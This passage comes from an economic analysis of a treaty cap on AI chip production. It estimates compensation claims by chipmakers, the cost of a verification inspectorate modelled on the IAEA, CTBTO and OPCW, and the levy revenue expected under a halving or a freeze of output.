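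TSMC could document its expectations better than most companies. 张 reports that TSMC said on its October earnings call that it plans capacity around customers' product plans for several years ahead and sends staff to American data centres to check on construction and power supply. Even so, UBS forecasts that TSMC's capital spending in 2027 will be $90 billion and Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion, while the average in a Bloomberg survey is $75 billion. With forecasts $15 billion apart for one company's spending next year, governments and companies are unlikely to agree on what a whole industry would have earned over the life of a cap.

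### Paying only for money already spent

A narrower promise would cover investments that companies made before the cap and can no longer recover. Nvidia would have little to claim. It owns no chip factories, and half of its data-centre sales would still bring in about $160 billion a year in gross profit, more than four times its operating expenses. Its main risk is the parts it has ordered. About half of next fiscal year's $203 billion in purchases would be surplus, but suppliers would not yet have made most of them. If three months' worth of the surplus were already in production, Nvidia or its suppliers would be left with parts that cost $25 billion. They might still use these parts later, while the cap is in force, so the loss could be close to zero.

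TSMC has invested much more. It has nearly 20 plants under construction and is spending $60–64 billion in 2026. *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that 70–80% of this will go to leading-edge processes and another 10–20% to advanced packaging, testing, mask-making and related capacity. Leading-edge processes will get $43–50 billion, and if accelerators account for 12–25% of that, their share is $5–12 billion. Packaging and the related capacity will get $6–12 billion, and accelerators use nearly all of TSMC's most advanced packaging.

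Not all of this would be lost, because TSMC could use many of its wafer machines to make chips for phone makers. It is already converting equipment from its 5-nanometre process to make 3-nanometre chips, and it shifts production between processes as demand changes. TSMC's claim could therefore range from just the $6 billion for packaging to about $50 billion, which is two years of spending on both categories. The high figure covers two years because most of TSMC's packaging capacity is no more than two years old.

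Morningstar puts TSMC's total planned investment in Arizona at $265 billion, but under this baseline the company would get no compensation for plants it has announced and not begun. TSMC has already finished building its second Arizona plant, is installing the equipment and expects to begin production in the third quarter of 2027. To limit this part of the bill, governments would have to announce the baseline well before the cap, because every month of construction adds to the claim.

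A comparison with TSMC, which invests about a third of its revenue, gives a rough estimate of memory makers' losses. If memory makers invest the same share of the $78 billion a year they receive for memory in accelerators, they spend about $26 billion a year on equipment and plants for HBM. That may be too high, because their revenue has risen much faster than their output. They could use most of the wafer equipment for ordinary memory, but not the machines that stack and test HBM. If those machines account for a quarter of that investment, memory makers would lose about $6 billion on one year's spending. If they recovered nothing from two years of spending, they would lose about $50 billion.

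SK hynix's long-term contracts with its largest customers make it harder to tell who has lost money. A customer bears the loss if it has to pay for HBM it can't use, but SK hynix bears it if it releases the customer from the contract. Both companies might apply to the fund, so officials would have to check each contract to avoid compensating the same loss twice.

Data-centre owners spend about $135 billion a year on buildings and power supply for accelerators. A cap that halved accelerator production would leave half of one year's new sites, worth about $70 billion, unfinished and without chips. If owners found another use for half of that space, they would lose about $35 billion.

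| Claimant | Current profit, per year | Expected profit, per year | Money already spent, once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $160 billion | $260–355 billion | $0–25 billion |
| AMD, Broadcom, Google, Amazon | $30 billion | $45–65 billion | small |
| Memory makers | $28 billion | $45–60 billion | $6–50 billion |
| TSMC | $12 billion | $20–25 billion | $6–50 billion |
| Owners of unfinished data centres | – | – | $35–70 billion |
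| Total if the cap halves output | up to $230 billion | $370–505 billion | $47–195 billion |
| Total if the cap freezes output | 0 | $140–275 billion | $12–100 billion |

Nvidia has about 70% of the claims in the two profit columns but at most a small part of those in the last column, which covers past spending. TSMC's claim is larger in the last column, because two years of its spending could be worth four times its annual loss of profit. Governments that need Taiwan's and South Korea's cooperation more than Nvidia's may therefore prefer to reimburse past spending.

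Under a freeze, the last column counts only TSMC and the memory makers, because their new capacity was meant for growth that would no longer happen. Most new data centres would still get their chips, so the column excludes them.

### Buyers and countries without a chip industry

Buyers lose by paying more for the chips they still get and by going without the rest. Suppose a cloud operator would have paid up to $150 for a chip that sells for $100. If the cap raises the price to $200, the operator doesn't buy the chip and loses the $50 difference between the chip's value to it and the old price. Across all the chips that the cap keeps from being made, this second loss totals $65 billion a year at an elasticity of 1.5, $105 billion at 1 and $165 billion at 0.7.

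The higher price of the remaining chips costs buyers more than this, but compensating them for it makes little sense. If the fund refunded part of the price of every chip, buyers would bid more, and the price would rise by about the size of the refund. Many large buyers also own chips that would become more valuable under a cap. So compensation is easiest to justify for companies that rent all their computing power, such as AI start-ups, and for research groups without their own chips.

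Some countries would have to give up hopes of an independent chip industry. The notes to the treaty draft on the website If Anyone Builds It propose easier rules for selling chips between member countries than for selling the machines that make them. The reason given is that a chip is useful for only a few years, while a country that acquired a whole supply chain and then left the treaty could keep making chips for much longer. A member country without chip plants would then depend on other members for chips as long as the treaty lasted.

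China has the most to give up. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If Huawei and its suppliers earned as much on each as Nvidia and its suppliers do, their margin at that rate would be about $7 billion a year, or $13 billion if they have since grown by 80%, like the rest of the industry. They probably earn less, but China's government may care less about profit than about having chips that no other country can withhold.

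TSMC's foreign plants give some idea of what such security costs. The company expects them to lower its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next few years, or about $6.5 billion a year at its current revenue. If a cap made some plants unnecessary, TSMC would probably close the expensive ones abroad first, and the United States and Japan would lose some of the plants they had persuaded it to build. Adding the $6.5 billion to China's claim gives a range of $13.5–19.5 billion a year for all countries. Governments could also compensate countries with chips instead of money, by guaranteeing each a share of the capped supply. The notes to the treaty draft treat access to chips as a reason to join.

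### Why carbon permits suggest a much smaller bill

Economists have studied the same problem for carbon permits. In *Impacts of Alternative Emissions Allowance Allocation Methods Under a Federal Cap-and-Trade Program*, Hafstead, Goulder and Dworsky (2010) tested ways of handing out greenhouse gas permits in a model of the whole American economy. They found that companies need surprisingly few free permits. Giving away fewer than 15% is generally enough to prevent a loss of profit, and the government could auction the rest. The model represents companies' investment in equipment in unusual detail, because a company that can't quickly sell or replace its equipment loses more profit when a cap arrives.

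The share is low because customers pay most of the cost. Suppose a company emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide and needs a $20 permit for each tonne, or $2,000 in total. If it recovers $1,800 by raising its prices, it loses only $200, plus the profit on a few lost sales. Ten free permits would make up the $200, and a few more would cover the lost profit.

Chip suppliers would need much more than 15% of the permits as compensation, because their margins are high. With a demand elasticity of 1, a cap that halves output creates a scarcity premium equal to 50% of former revenue, and suppliers lose their margin on the half they no longer sell. The share of the premium they need therefore equals their margin, however deep the cap is. That share is 15% for an industry with a 15% margin and 85% for the accelerator supply chain, which has an 85% margin.

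| Supplier's margin | Share of the premium needed if elasticity is 0.7 | If elasticity is 1 | If elasticity is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9% | 15% | 26% |
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 85% |
| 85% | 50% | 85% | 145% |

These figures assume a cap that halves output. In the last column, compensating suppliers with an 85% margin would take more than the whole premium, because an elasticity of 1.5 is above the break-even value.

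Another reason to expect a higher share for chips is that a chip company that needs a permit for every unit of capacity can use fewer permits only by selling less capacity. A power company can reduce its emissions by burning gas instead of coal and still sell as much electricity. The 15% figure would be a reasonable guide only if governments refused to compensate most of the existing margin, on the grounds that it was rent and companies would have kept supplying chips without it.

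### What inspectors would have to check

Studies of chip verification cover feasibility in much more detail than cost. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers technical feasibility and leaves out legal and commercial obstacles. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses costs qualitatively. For example, it says that equipment to monitor the connections between chips would probably be cheap because companies could adapt what they already have, while extra physical security could be expensive.

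The United States has an official cost estimate for one small piece of the system. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exporters to use security measures such as audits, legal attestations or location trackers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend $12 million through 2031 and need ten more employees, at $240,000 each a year, to write the rules, handle licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate doesn't include what exporters would spend on the security measures, because American budget law doesn't count the conditions of an export licence as a mandate on companies.

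A global cap would need inspectors at only a few factories. According to the notes to the treaty draft, only two or three plants probably support the 5-nanometre process behind most AI chips. If inspectors counted HBM stacks as well as finished modules, a company could not hide production by falsifying only one set of records.

Once chips leave the factory, inspectors have to check that they are where their owners say. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compare several methods that could be in use within about a year. The cheapest of the effective ones measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Many chips can already prove their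 identity electronically, which keeps the cost down. But the method doesn't work while a chip is in a box or a warehouse.

Visits are more reliable and cost more. Inspectors compare serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the official records. This can take time because inspectors may also have to rule out fakes. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. Prosecutors allege that the men replaced the missing machines with dummies carrying copied serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether machines work and look for signs of tampering on the labels.

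*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as ready to use now, but notes that they need a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Yet the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would require continuous monitoring at some sites. If the inspecting body could not be confident that chips were doing only permitted work, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors or approved equipment would have to confirm continuously that they stayed off.

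### What three existing inspectorates cost

Three international bodies do comparable work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million goes to nuclear verification, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The IAEA reports that it carried out over 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 sites in 2024. Dividing the verification budget by the number of sites gives about €132,000 per site. NEI Magazine reports that inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, and dividing the same budget by that number gives about €12,000 per day. Much of that pays for things other than inspectors' salaries, such as analysing samples and data and operating equipment. Scher and colleagues note that the agency operates more than 1,400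 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors.

The nuclear test-ban organisation (CTBTO) monitors remotely for nuclear explosions. It has a 2026 budget of $139 million, over 300 staff (CTBTO, *The Organization*) and 307 certified monitoring facilities (Scoop, *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*). It practises on-site inspections but can't conduct real ones until the treaty enters into force. Its accounts are most useful for estimating start-up costs. CTBTO (2025) reports that it has spent or budgeted $558 million since 1997 to install and upgrade its stations, or about $1.8 million per facility now certified.

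The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants to check that they don't produce weapons. Its 2026 budget is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, with 210 inspections of industrial sites planned (OPCW 2025). For 2027, it plans 31 more inspections but only €1 million more for verification. That is about €31,000 for each extra inspection, compared with an average of €158,000 in 2026. Much of the verification budget evidently pays for laboratories, records and permanent staff, so an extra inspection costs less than the average one.

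| Organisation | What it checks | Budget for 2026 | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Nuclear material and facilities | $516 million, of which $200 million is for verification | $154,000 per site |
| CTBTO | Signs of nuclear tests, from monitoring stations | $139 million | $454,000 per station |
| OPCW | Chemical plants and former weapons sites | $97 million, of which $39 million is for verification | up to $185,000 per industrial inspection |

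The table converts euros at €0.856 to the dollar, the rate the CTBTO used in July 2025.

All three depend heavily on countries' dues. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* reports that the United States and China provide 45% of the IAEA's annual budget and that both increasingly fail to pay on time. In June 2026 the agency's director warned that it might soon be unable to meet its legal obligations. According to G77 (2026), a group of developing countries that worries about the agency's independence, voluntary contributions made up 34.7% of the agency's revenue in 2025 and had fallen by 5.1% from the year before. The OPCW's budget decision lists 32 countries in arrears.

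Depending on the United States and China for dues would be a problem for a chip inspectorate, because it would inspect those two countries most. A levy paid straight to the inspectorate could give it income that neither country had to approve every year.

### An estimate for a chip inspectorate

The cost of verification depends mostly on the number of data centres. Buyers spend about $540 billion a year on accelerators and the equipment sold with them. At roughly $40 billion per gigawatt, that buys 13.5 gigawatts of capacity a year. If installed chips equal two years of current sales, they need about 27 gigawatts, which could fit in 500 sites averaging 54 megawatts. Universities and smaller companies might add another 2,000 small sites.

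Factories would need inspectors day and night. Keeping two on duty at all times takes about ten employees to cover shifts, weekends and holidays. At CBO's figure of $240,000 per employee, plus the same amount for offices, travel and support, inspecting each factory would cost $4.8 million a year. Data centre visits would cost $14,300 per inspector-day, based on the IAEA's average. The middle case assumes that two inspectors visit each large site for three days every month and each small site for two days twice a year.

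| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories with permanent inspectors | 30 sites, $144 million | 60 sites, $288 million | 100 sites, $480 million |
| Large data centres | 200 sites, 24 inspector-days each, $69 million | 500 sites, 72 inspector-days each, $515 million | 1,000 sites with permanent inspectors, $4.8 billion |
| Small data centres | 500 sites, 4 inspector-days each, $29 million | 2,000 sites, 8 inspector-days each, $229 million | 5,000 sites, 8 inspector-days each, $572 million |
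| Cameras and other equipment | $104 million | $254 million | $499 million |
| Chip register and data analysis | $50 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Total per year | $0.4 billion | $1.4 billion | $6.6 billion |

The equipment row applies the CTBTO's annual cost per station to every factory and large data centre. This probably overstates the total, because the IAEA's cost per inspector-day already includes some equipment. Installing the equipment in the middle case would cost another $1 billion at the start, at the CTBTO's $1.8 million per station.

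In the middle case, inspectors would spend 52,000 days a year at data centres, nearly four times as many as IAEA inspectors spend in the field. The whole inspectorate would cost seven times the IAEA's verification budget, but it would still not be a large agency by American standards. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Trump administration requested $450 million for 2027 for the bureau that enforces export controls on all controlled products, and they doubt that amount would be enough.

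Most of the gap between the middle and high cases comes from keeping inspectors permanently at every large data centre, which adds over $4 billion. Governments could avoid most of that cost by relying first on location checks and cameras, and sending inspectors only when something looked wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend this kind of layered system. But cameras can be fooled, increasingly with AI-generated video, so a treaty between countries that deeply distrust each other might need permanent inspectors.

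### What companies would spend to comply

Security hardware would add little to the price of a chip. A circuit that enlarged the dies of a B200 by 1% would cost about $9 per chip. Companies would also have to design and test it, and protect it from tampering. If all this came to $10–100 per accelerator, and the capped industry made the equivalent of seven million B200s a year, the total would be $70–700 million a year.

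Data centres would need staff to keep inventories, accompany inspectors and guard sensitive information. If each of 500 large sites needed 5–20 extra employees, at $240,000 per employee per year, this would cost $0.6–2.4 billion a year.

The largest cost to companies could be lost performance. Scher and colleagues consider limiting the speed of connections between chips so that a data centre can run finished models but not train new ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that careful limits need not reduce performance much for text, but governments might have to block the generation of images and other content that uses a lot of bandwidth. If verification made computing equipment 0.1–2% less useful, the loss on equipment worth $540 billion a year would be $0.5–11 billion.

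Together these costs come to $1.2–14 billion a year. A middle estimate of about $4 billion assumes $30 of security hardware per chip, ten extra employees per large site and a 0.5% loss of performance. On that estimate, companies' costs would be roughly three times the inspectorate's and would not appear in its budget. Companies could ask the fund to reimburse them, but governments could reasonably refuse to compensate them for a limit that stops them from training new models, since that limit may be part of the treaty's purpose.

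### How the two bills compare

In the middle cases, the inspectorate and the companies together would spend about $5.5 billion a year on verification. If governments replaced all the current profit that suppliers lost, compensation would cost about 40 times as much. If they measured the losses against expected profit instead, it would cost 65–90 times as much. The inspectorate alone would cost less than 1% of the compensation in either case.

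The gap between compensation and verification costs is much smaller if governments reimburse only money already spent. The midpoint of the estimates for that spending is about $120 billion, or $24 billion a year over five years, which is four to five times the cost of verification. Verification could even cost more than compensation, since the lowest estimate of money already spent is about $9 billion a year over five years and the most intensive verification could cost over $20 billion a year.

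Under a freeze with current profit as the baseline, suppliers would have no compensation to claim, so verification would make up almost all of the cost. A freeze would be no easier to verify than a deeper cap, because inspectors would have to visit the same factories and data centres.

Governments have little reason to economise on the inspectorate, because it costs so little compared with the money at stake. At an elasticity of 1, halving output would create a premium of $270 billion a year. Doubling the inspectorate's $1.4 billion budget would then pay for itself if the extra inspectors raised the capture rate by about half a percentage point.

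## Revenue set against costs under two caps

Nvidia's data-centre sales come to about $430 billion a year at the pace of the quarter to October 2026. If a cap halves the number of chips sold and the elasticity of demand is 1, the price doubles. Buyers would have paid $215 billion at the old price for the half that Nvidia still sells, so the doubling adds a scarcity premium of another $215 billion. At an elasticity of 0.7, the price rises to 2.69 times its old level and the premium is $364 billion. At 1.5, the price rises to 1.59 times its old level and the premium is $126 billion. Nvidia also loses its 75% margin on the half it no longer sells, which comes to $161 billion.

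Now suppose the cap freezes output while demand at today's price grows by 75%. At an elasticity of 1, the price rises by 75% and the premium is $323 billion. The premium is $526 billion at an elasticity of 0.7 and $194 billion at 1.5. If Nvidia could have supplied every extra chip, the cap would cost it $242 billion in expected margin.

Newer evidence doesn't justify a narrower range of elasticities. In June 2026 Citadel Securities thought users had become more sensitive to the cost of AI and were moving to cheaper models, which suggests a higher elasticity. But *State of AI* found that many users will pay extra for quality or reliability, which suggests a lower one.

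### Adding the other makers

Google's TPUs are the largest group of chips missing from Nvidia's accounts. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined capacity of 2 million H100s. At the $5,200 per H100-equivalent that Google has been paying, a year of shipments at that pace costs $42 billion. At the B200's price per H100-equivalent, the same capacity would cost about $120 billion.

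If Nvidia accounts for 80% of the world's accelerator sales, all other makers sell about $108 billion a year, which is within that range. Once outside customers such as Anthropic buy TPUs, the prices in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* will reflect what those customers pay, which should make the estimate more reliable.

A levy that missed TPUs would leave out a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google holds around 25% of the computing power sold since 2022, and that TPUs provide about three quarters of Google's share. Google's TPUs therefore make up almost a fifth of the total.

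With the other makers included, buyers spend about $540 billion a year, and every premium is 26% larger than for Nvidia alone. Suppliers' losses from a halving grow more, from $161 billion to $230 billion a year, because the larger figure also includes TSMC and the memory makers. Both tables of net revenue cover the whole market.

### A cap that halves output

At an elasticity of 1, the premium is $270 billion. At a 50% capture rate, the fund receives $135 billion, $1.4 billion of which pays for an inspectorate. Whether the remaining $134 billion is enough depends on what governments have promised suppliers.

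Reimbursing only money already spent would cost about $24 billion a year over five years, at the midpoint of the estimates, and leave the fund with $110 billion. Replacing all of today's lost profit would leave the fund $96 billion short.

Governments could reduce that shortfall by deducting from suppliers' claim what they gain from the higher price. In the middle estimate of the capture rate, sellers keep 35% of the premium on the chips the levy covers, which is about 30% of the whole premium, or $81 billion. Deducting this reduces the shortfall to $15 billion. But this assumes that sellers charge as much as buyers will pay. Nvidia has often rationed its chips instead, and if it did so under a cap, cloud operators would get the $81 billion.

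| Cap halves output, $ billion a year | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 | Negative above an elasticity of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity premium | 457 | 270 | 159 | – |
| Fund receives half | 228 | 135 | 79 | – |
| Left after the inspectorate | 227 | 134 | 78 | – |
| Net, paying for money already spent | 203 | 110 | 54 | 4.0 |
| Net, paying for current profit minus the premium sellers keep | 134 | −15 | −105 | 0.95 |
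| Net, paying for current profit in full | −3 | −96 | −152 | 0.69 |
| Net, paying for expected profit in full, with demand up 75% | 167 | −169 | −330 | 0.80 |

Suppliers can claim expected profit only if demand is growing, so the last row uses a larger premium. With demand up 75% and output halved, buyers would want 3.5 times as many chips at today's price as they could get. At an elasticity of 1, the premium is $675 billion and the fund receives $338 billion, far less than the $505 billion claim. The surplus at an elasticity of 0.7 is hard to believe, because it requires chips to cost six times as much as they do now and buyers to spend over 40% more on data centres than they would without a cap.

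### A cap that freezes output

How much demand will grow is uncertain. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia's finance chief repeated the forecast of 75% revenue growth for fiscal 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). That is growth of only 60% from the October quarter's pace, which is the base for the $540 billion.

But supply limits that forecast, and customers' own forecasts pointed to a doubling, or about 83% above October's pace. Demand growth of 75% is between the two forecasts, closer to the customers'.

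Suppliers can't claim compensation for profit on chips they could not have made. At 60% growth, they give up $275 billion a year in expected profit, so the claim has to use that figure. If they could have met all the demand, the claim would be $344 billion.

| Cap freezes output, demand up 75%, $ billion a year | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 | Negative above an elasticity of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
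| Scarcity premium | 661 | 405 | 244 | – |
| Fund receives half | 331 | 203 | 122 | – |
| Net, guaranteeing current profit only | 329 | 201 | 121 | no plausible value |
| Net, paying for money already spent | 318 | 190 | 110 | 12 |
| Net, paying for half the expected growth | 189 | 61 | −19 | 1.33 |
| Net, paying for expected profit minus the premium sellers keep | 253 | 48 | −81 | 1.13 |
| Net, paying for expected profit in full | 54 | −74 | −154 | 0.79 |

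All the net figures allow for the inspectorate, and a guarantee of current profit costs nothing under a freeze.

A freeze raises more revenue than a halving at each of the three elasticities and leaves suppliers with less to claim. That advantage depends on demand continuing to grow. If demand stopped growing, a freeze would create no premium, while a halving would still create one of $270 billion at an elasticity of 1.

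These figures treat a chip next year as equivalent to a chip today. A freeze on computing capacity would be tighter. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If capacity grows that fast and revenue grows by 75%, the price per H100-equivalent falls to 70% of today's level. If capacity were frozen, at an elasticity of 1, the price would instead rise to 175% of today's level, so the premium would be $567 billion. Suppliers would also have a larger claim, because they would lose about $480 billion in expected margin.

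### What moves the result most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The baseline for both caps is an elasticity of 1, a capture rate of 50% and full compensation for lost profit, measured as current profit for the halving and expected profit for the freeze. Baseline demand growth is zero for the halving and 75% for the freeze.

| Change, $ billion a year | Halving (starts at −96) | Freeze (starts at −74) |
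|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 0.7 | −3 | +54 |
| Elasticity of 1.5 | −152 | −154 |
| Demand grows 23%, payments unchanged | −34 | −214 |
| Demand grows 83%, payments unchanged | +128 | −52 |
| Capture rate of 20% | −177 | −195 |
| Capture rate of 75% | −29 | +27 |
| Compensation only for money already spent | +110 | +190 |
| Levy also takes 29% of the existing margin, with no refund | −45 | +28 |
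| Inspectorate costs $6.6 billion | −102 | −79 |

Under a freeze, the choice of what to compensate changes the result by $264 billion, more than any other row in the table. Under a halving, demand growth matters slightly more than that choice. The elasticity and the capture rate each change the result by about $150 billion under a halving and by more than $200 billion under a freeze. Even the most expensive inspectorate changes it by only about $5 billion.

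The 23% growth figure comes from analysts' forecasts made before Nvidia published its own. They had projected revenue of about $570 billion for fiscal 2028, 23% above October's pace (Gerut 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). If governments agreed to base payments on Nvidia's forecast and the analysts turned out to be right, a freeze would leave the fund $214 billion short, because it would be replacing profits that nobody would have earned. Governments could limit this risk by linking the payments to chip rents, which would fall if demand fell short of the forecast.

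Experts disagree about how long demand will outrun supply. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the analyst Benedict Evans considers the shortage temporary because companies are spending a trillion dollars or more on data centres and models keep getting cheaper to run.

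The capture rate matters less if governments reduce each seller's compensation by the premium it keeps. If a higher levy takes another $20 billion from Nvidia, Nvidia's claim grows by $20 billion and the fund gains nothing. Only money that would otherwise have gone to untaxed chips, smugglers or cloud operators improves the balance.

The same problem limits a levy on the existing margin. The American tariff on the H200 took 29% of Nvidia's margin on each chip. A levy that took the same share of the whole supply chain's margin would raise another $51 billion under a halving or $102 billion under a freeze, after exemptions and unpaid charges.

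### Five years of revenue

The formula gives the premium after chip rents have fully adjusted, but installed chips delay that adjustment. Earlier examples assumed that installed chips equal two years of current production. Measured by computing capacity, the figure is probably closer to one year. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, all chips ever sold equal about 1.1 years of sales at the latest pace. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would imply less than one year.

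With fewer installed chips, a cap causes scarcity sooner. Suppose installed chips equal one year of production and wear out after four years, while new ones last six. Buyers pay for a new chip in proportion to the rent it will earn over those six years. Suppose also that the elasticity is 1 and that, under the freeze, demand rises once by 75% and then stays level.

Evasion will probably grow as smugglers and tax advisers learn the system, so the table assumes officials collect 90% of the money due in the first year and five percentage points less each year after that.

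| Year | Halving: premium | Halving: fund receives | Freeze: premium | Freeze: fund receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $172 billion | $85 billion | $299 billion | $149 billion |
| 2 | $208 billion | $98 billion | $344 billion | $161 billion |
| 3 | $234 billion | $103 billion | $371 billion | $164 billion |
| 4 | $254 billion | $105 billion | $390 billion | $162 billion |
| 5 | $270 billion | $104 billion | $405 billion | $157 billion |

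Over five years, the fund receives $496 billion under the halving and $792 billion under the freeze. The halving total is about a quarter less than five payments of $135 billion.

The slow start makes it harder to pay compensation. If payments under a halving start at $230 billion and fall by $46 billion a year, the fund is $146 billion short in the first year, $88 billion in the second and $36 billion in the third. By then it has borrowed about $270 billion. It runs a surplus from the fourth year, but after five years it still owes around $200 billion before interest. A one-off charge on installed chips would help a lot at the beginning. Their owners gain about 95 cents for every dollar of premium on the first year's new chips, so a charge with the same capture rate could raise around $80 billion.

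**Software.** Better software reduces the number of chips needed for each token, but it also makes tokens cheaper, so people use more of them. If software doubles the tokens a chip can produce, demand for chips at a given price is multiplied by 2<sup>t−1</sup>, where t is the elasticity of demand for tokens. At t = 0.7, demand for chips falls by 19%. At t = 1 it doesn't change, and at t = 1.5 it rises by 41%. *State of AI* describes some evidence of such a rise, in which people found so many new uses for very cheap and fast models that they consumed more tokens in total.

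Progress of this kind is already fast. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth in the capacity to run AI agents with a 2.6-fold increase in raw computing power. Each unit of computing power therefore did about 1.8 times as much work, probably because of better software and faster memory. Companies' forecasts presumably already allow for such improvements, so only extra progress caused by the cap should change the estimates.

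**Buyers' response to price.** A review of electricity studies, *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive* (2026), estimates the price elasticity of demand at 0.16 in the short run and 0.38 in the long run, after correcting for publication bias. If chip buyers also became more responsive over time, with their elasticity rising from 1 to 1.5 by the fifth year, the fund would receive only $61 billion that year under a halving and $94 billion under a freeze.

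*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) predicts the opposite. It argues that experimental users, who are sensitive to price, will make up a shrinking share of demand, while companies that have built AI into their products, or use it in vehicles and medical equipment, will find it hard to cut back. If the elasticity fell to 0.7 by the fifth year, the fund would receive $177 billion under a halving and $256 billion under a freeze. The electricity evidence seems more relevant to the first few years, because many businesses are still choosing which models to use. But it comes from a mature market, and AI is still spreading to new users.

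**Evasion.** Illegal production would reduce revenue because nobody would pay the levy on illegal chips, and because those chips would make legal ones less scarce. Suppose a cap halves the legal supply and secret factories add chips equal to 10% of what remains. At an elasticity of 1, the price would rise to 1.82 times its old level instead of doubling, and the premium on legal chips would fall by 18%, from $270 billion to $221 billion.

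Officials may have no reliable starting point for detecting an increase in smuggling, because Epoch AI doesn't explicitly model smuggled chips in its estimates of who owns computing power in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, analysts expect Huawei and another Chinese designer, Cambricon, to gain most from the shift away from Nvidia and AMD. After that shift, a levy collected from American designers would raise very little in China, so collection would depend more and more on Chinese officials.

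### Why the formula fails for a 90% cut

For a cap that removes 90% of output, the formula predicts a premium of $197 billion at an elasticity of 1.5, $486 billion at 1 and $1.4 trillion at 0.7. At an elasticity of 0.7, a chip would cost 27 times as much as it does today.

Buyers couldn't pay that. They now spend about $675 billion a year on data centres for accelerators, including the chips. With a tenth of the chips, they need only $13.5 billion for buildings and power supply, which leaves $661.5 billion for chips that cost $54 billion before the cap. Unless budgets grow, the premium therefore can't exceed $608 billion, and the elasticity can't be below about 0.92.

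Budgets may be somewhat larger than this. Krohn says in *Tokenmaxxing vs AI Hardware Bottlenecks* that the five largest cloud companies are on track to spend $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at almost $1 trillion a year. But even a $1 trillion budget would limit the premium to about $930 billion.

Buyers would also be unlikely to keep spending as much as they do now. At an elasticity of 1, a Rubin accelerator would cost about $550,000 instead of $55,000. If chips make up 42% of an AI company's costs, its total cost per token would rise almost fivefold. Many customers would stop using AI for all but their most valuable work. Evans points out that the surge in demand in early 2026 came almost entirely from software development, so there is little evidence yet that customers would pay such prices for most other uses.

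Existing contracts would make it even harder to pass the cost on. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers have ordered $2.5 trillion of cloud services that providers have not yet delivered. If those contracts fix the price, cloud operators would lose money on every expensive chip they bought to fulfil them.

| Assumption about a 90% cut | Price of a chip, relative to today | Premium, per year |
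|---|---|---|
| Constant elasticity of 0.7 | 27 times | $1,395 billion |
| Constant elasticity of 1 | 10 times | $486 billion |
| Buyers' budgets stay at $675 billion | at most 12 times | at most $608 billion |
| Elasticity of 1, first year, with installed chips | 5 times | $214 billion |
| Linear demand, starting at an elasticity of 1 | 1.9 times | $49 billion |

Assuming linear demand instead of a constant elasticity of 1 halves the estimated price premium when output is cut by 50%, and reduces it to a tenth when output is cut by 90%. Current evidence can't show which assumption is closer to the truth, because accelerators have never sold legally at close to ten times their normal price. Even smuggled B300 servers in China reached only about six times the factory price.

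Suppliers would lose about $414 billion a year in current profit, however buyers responded. At a 50% capture rate, the fund would fall short of replacing that profit by $172 billion a year if demand had a constant elasticity of 1, and by $391 billion a year if demand were linear.
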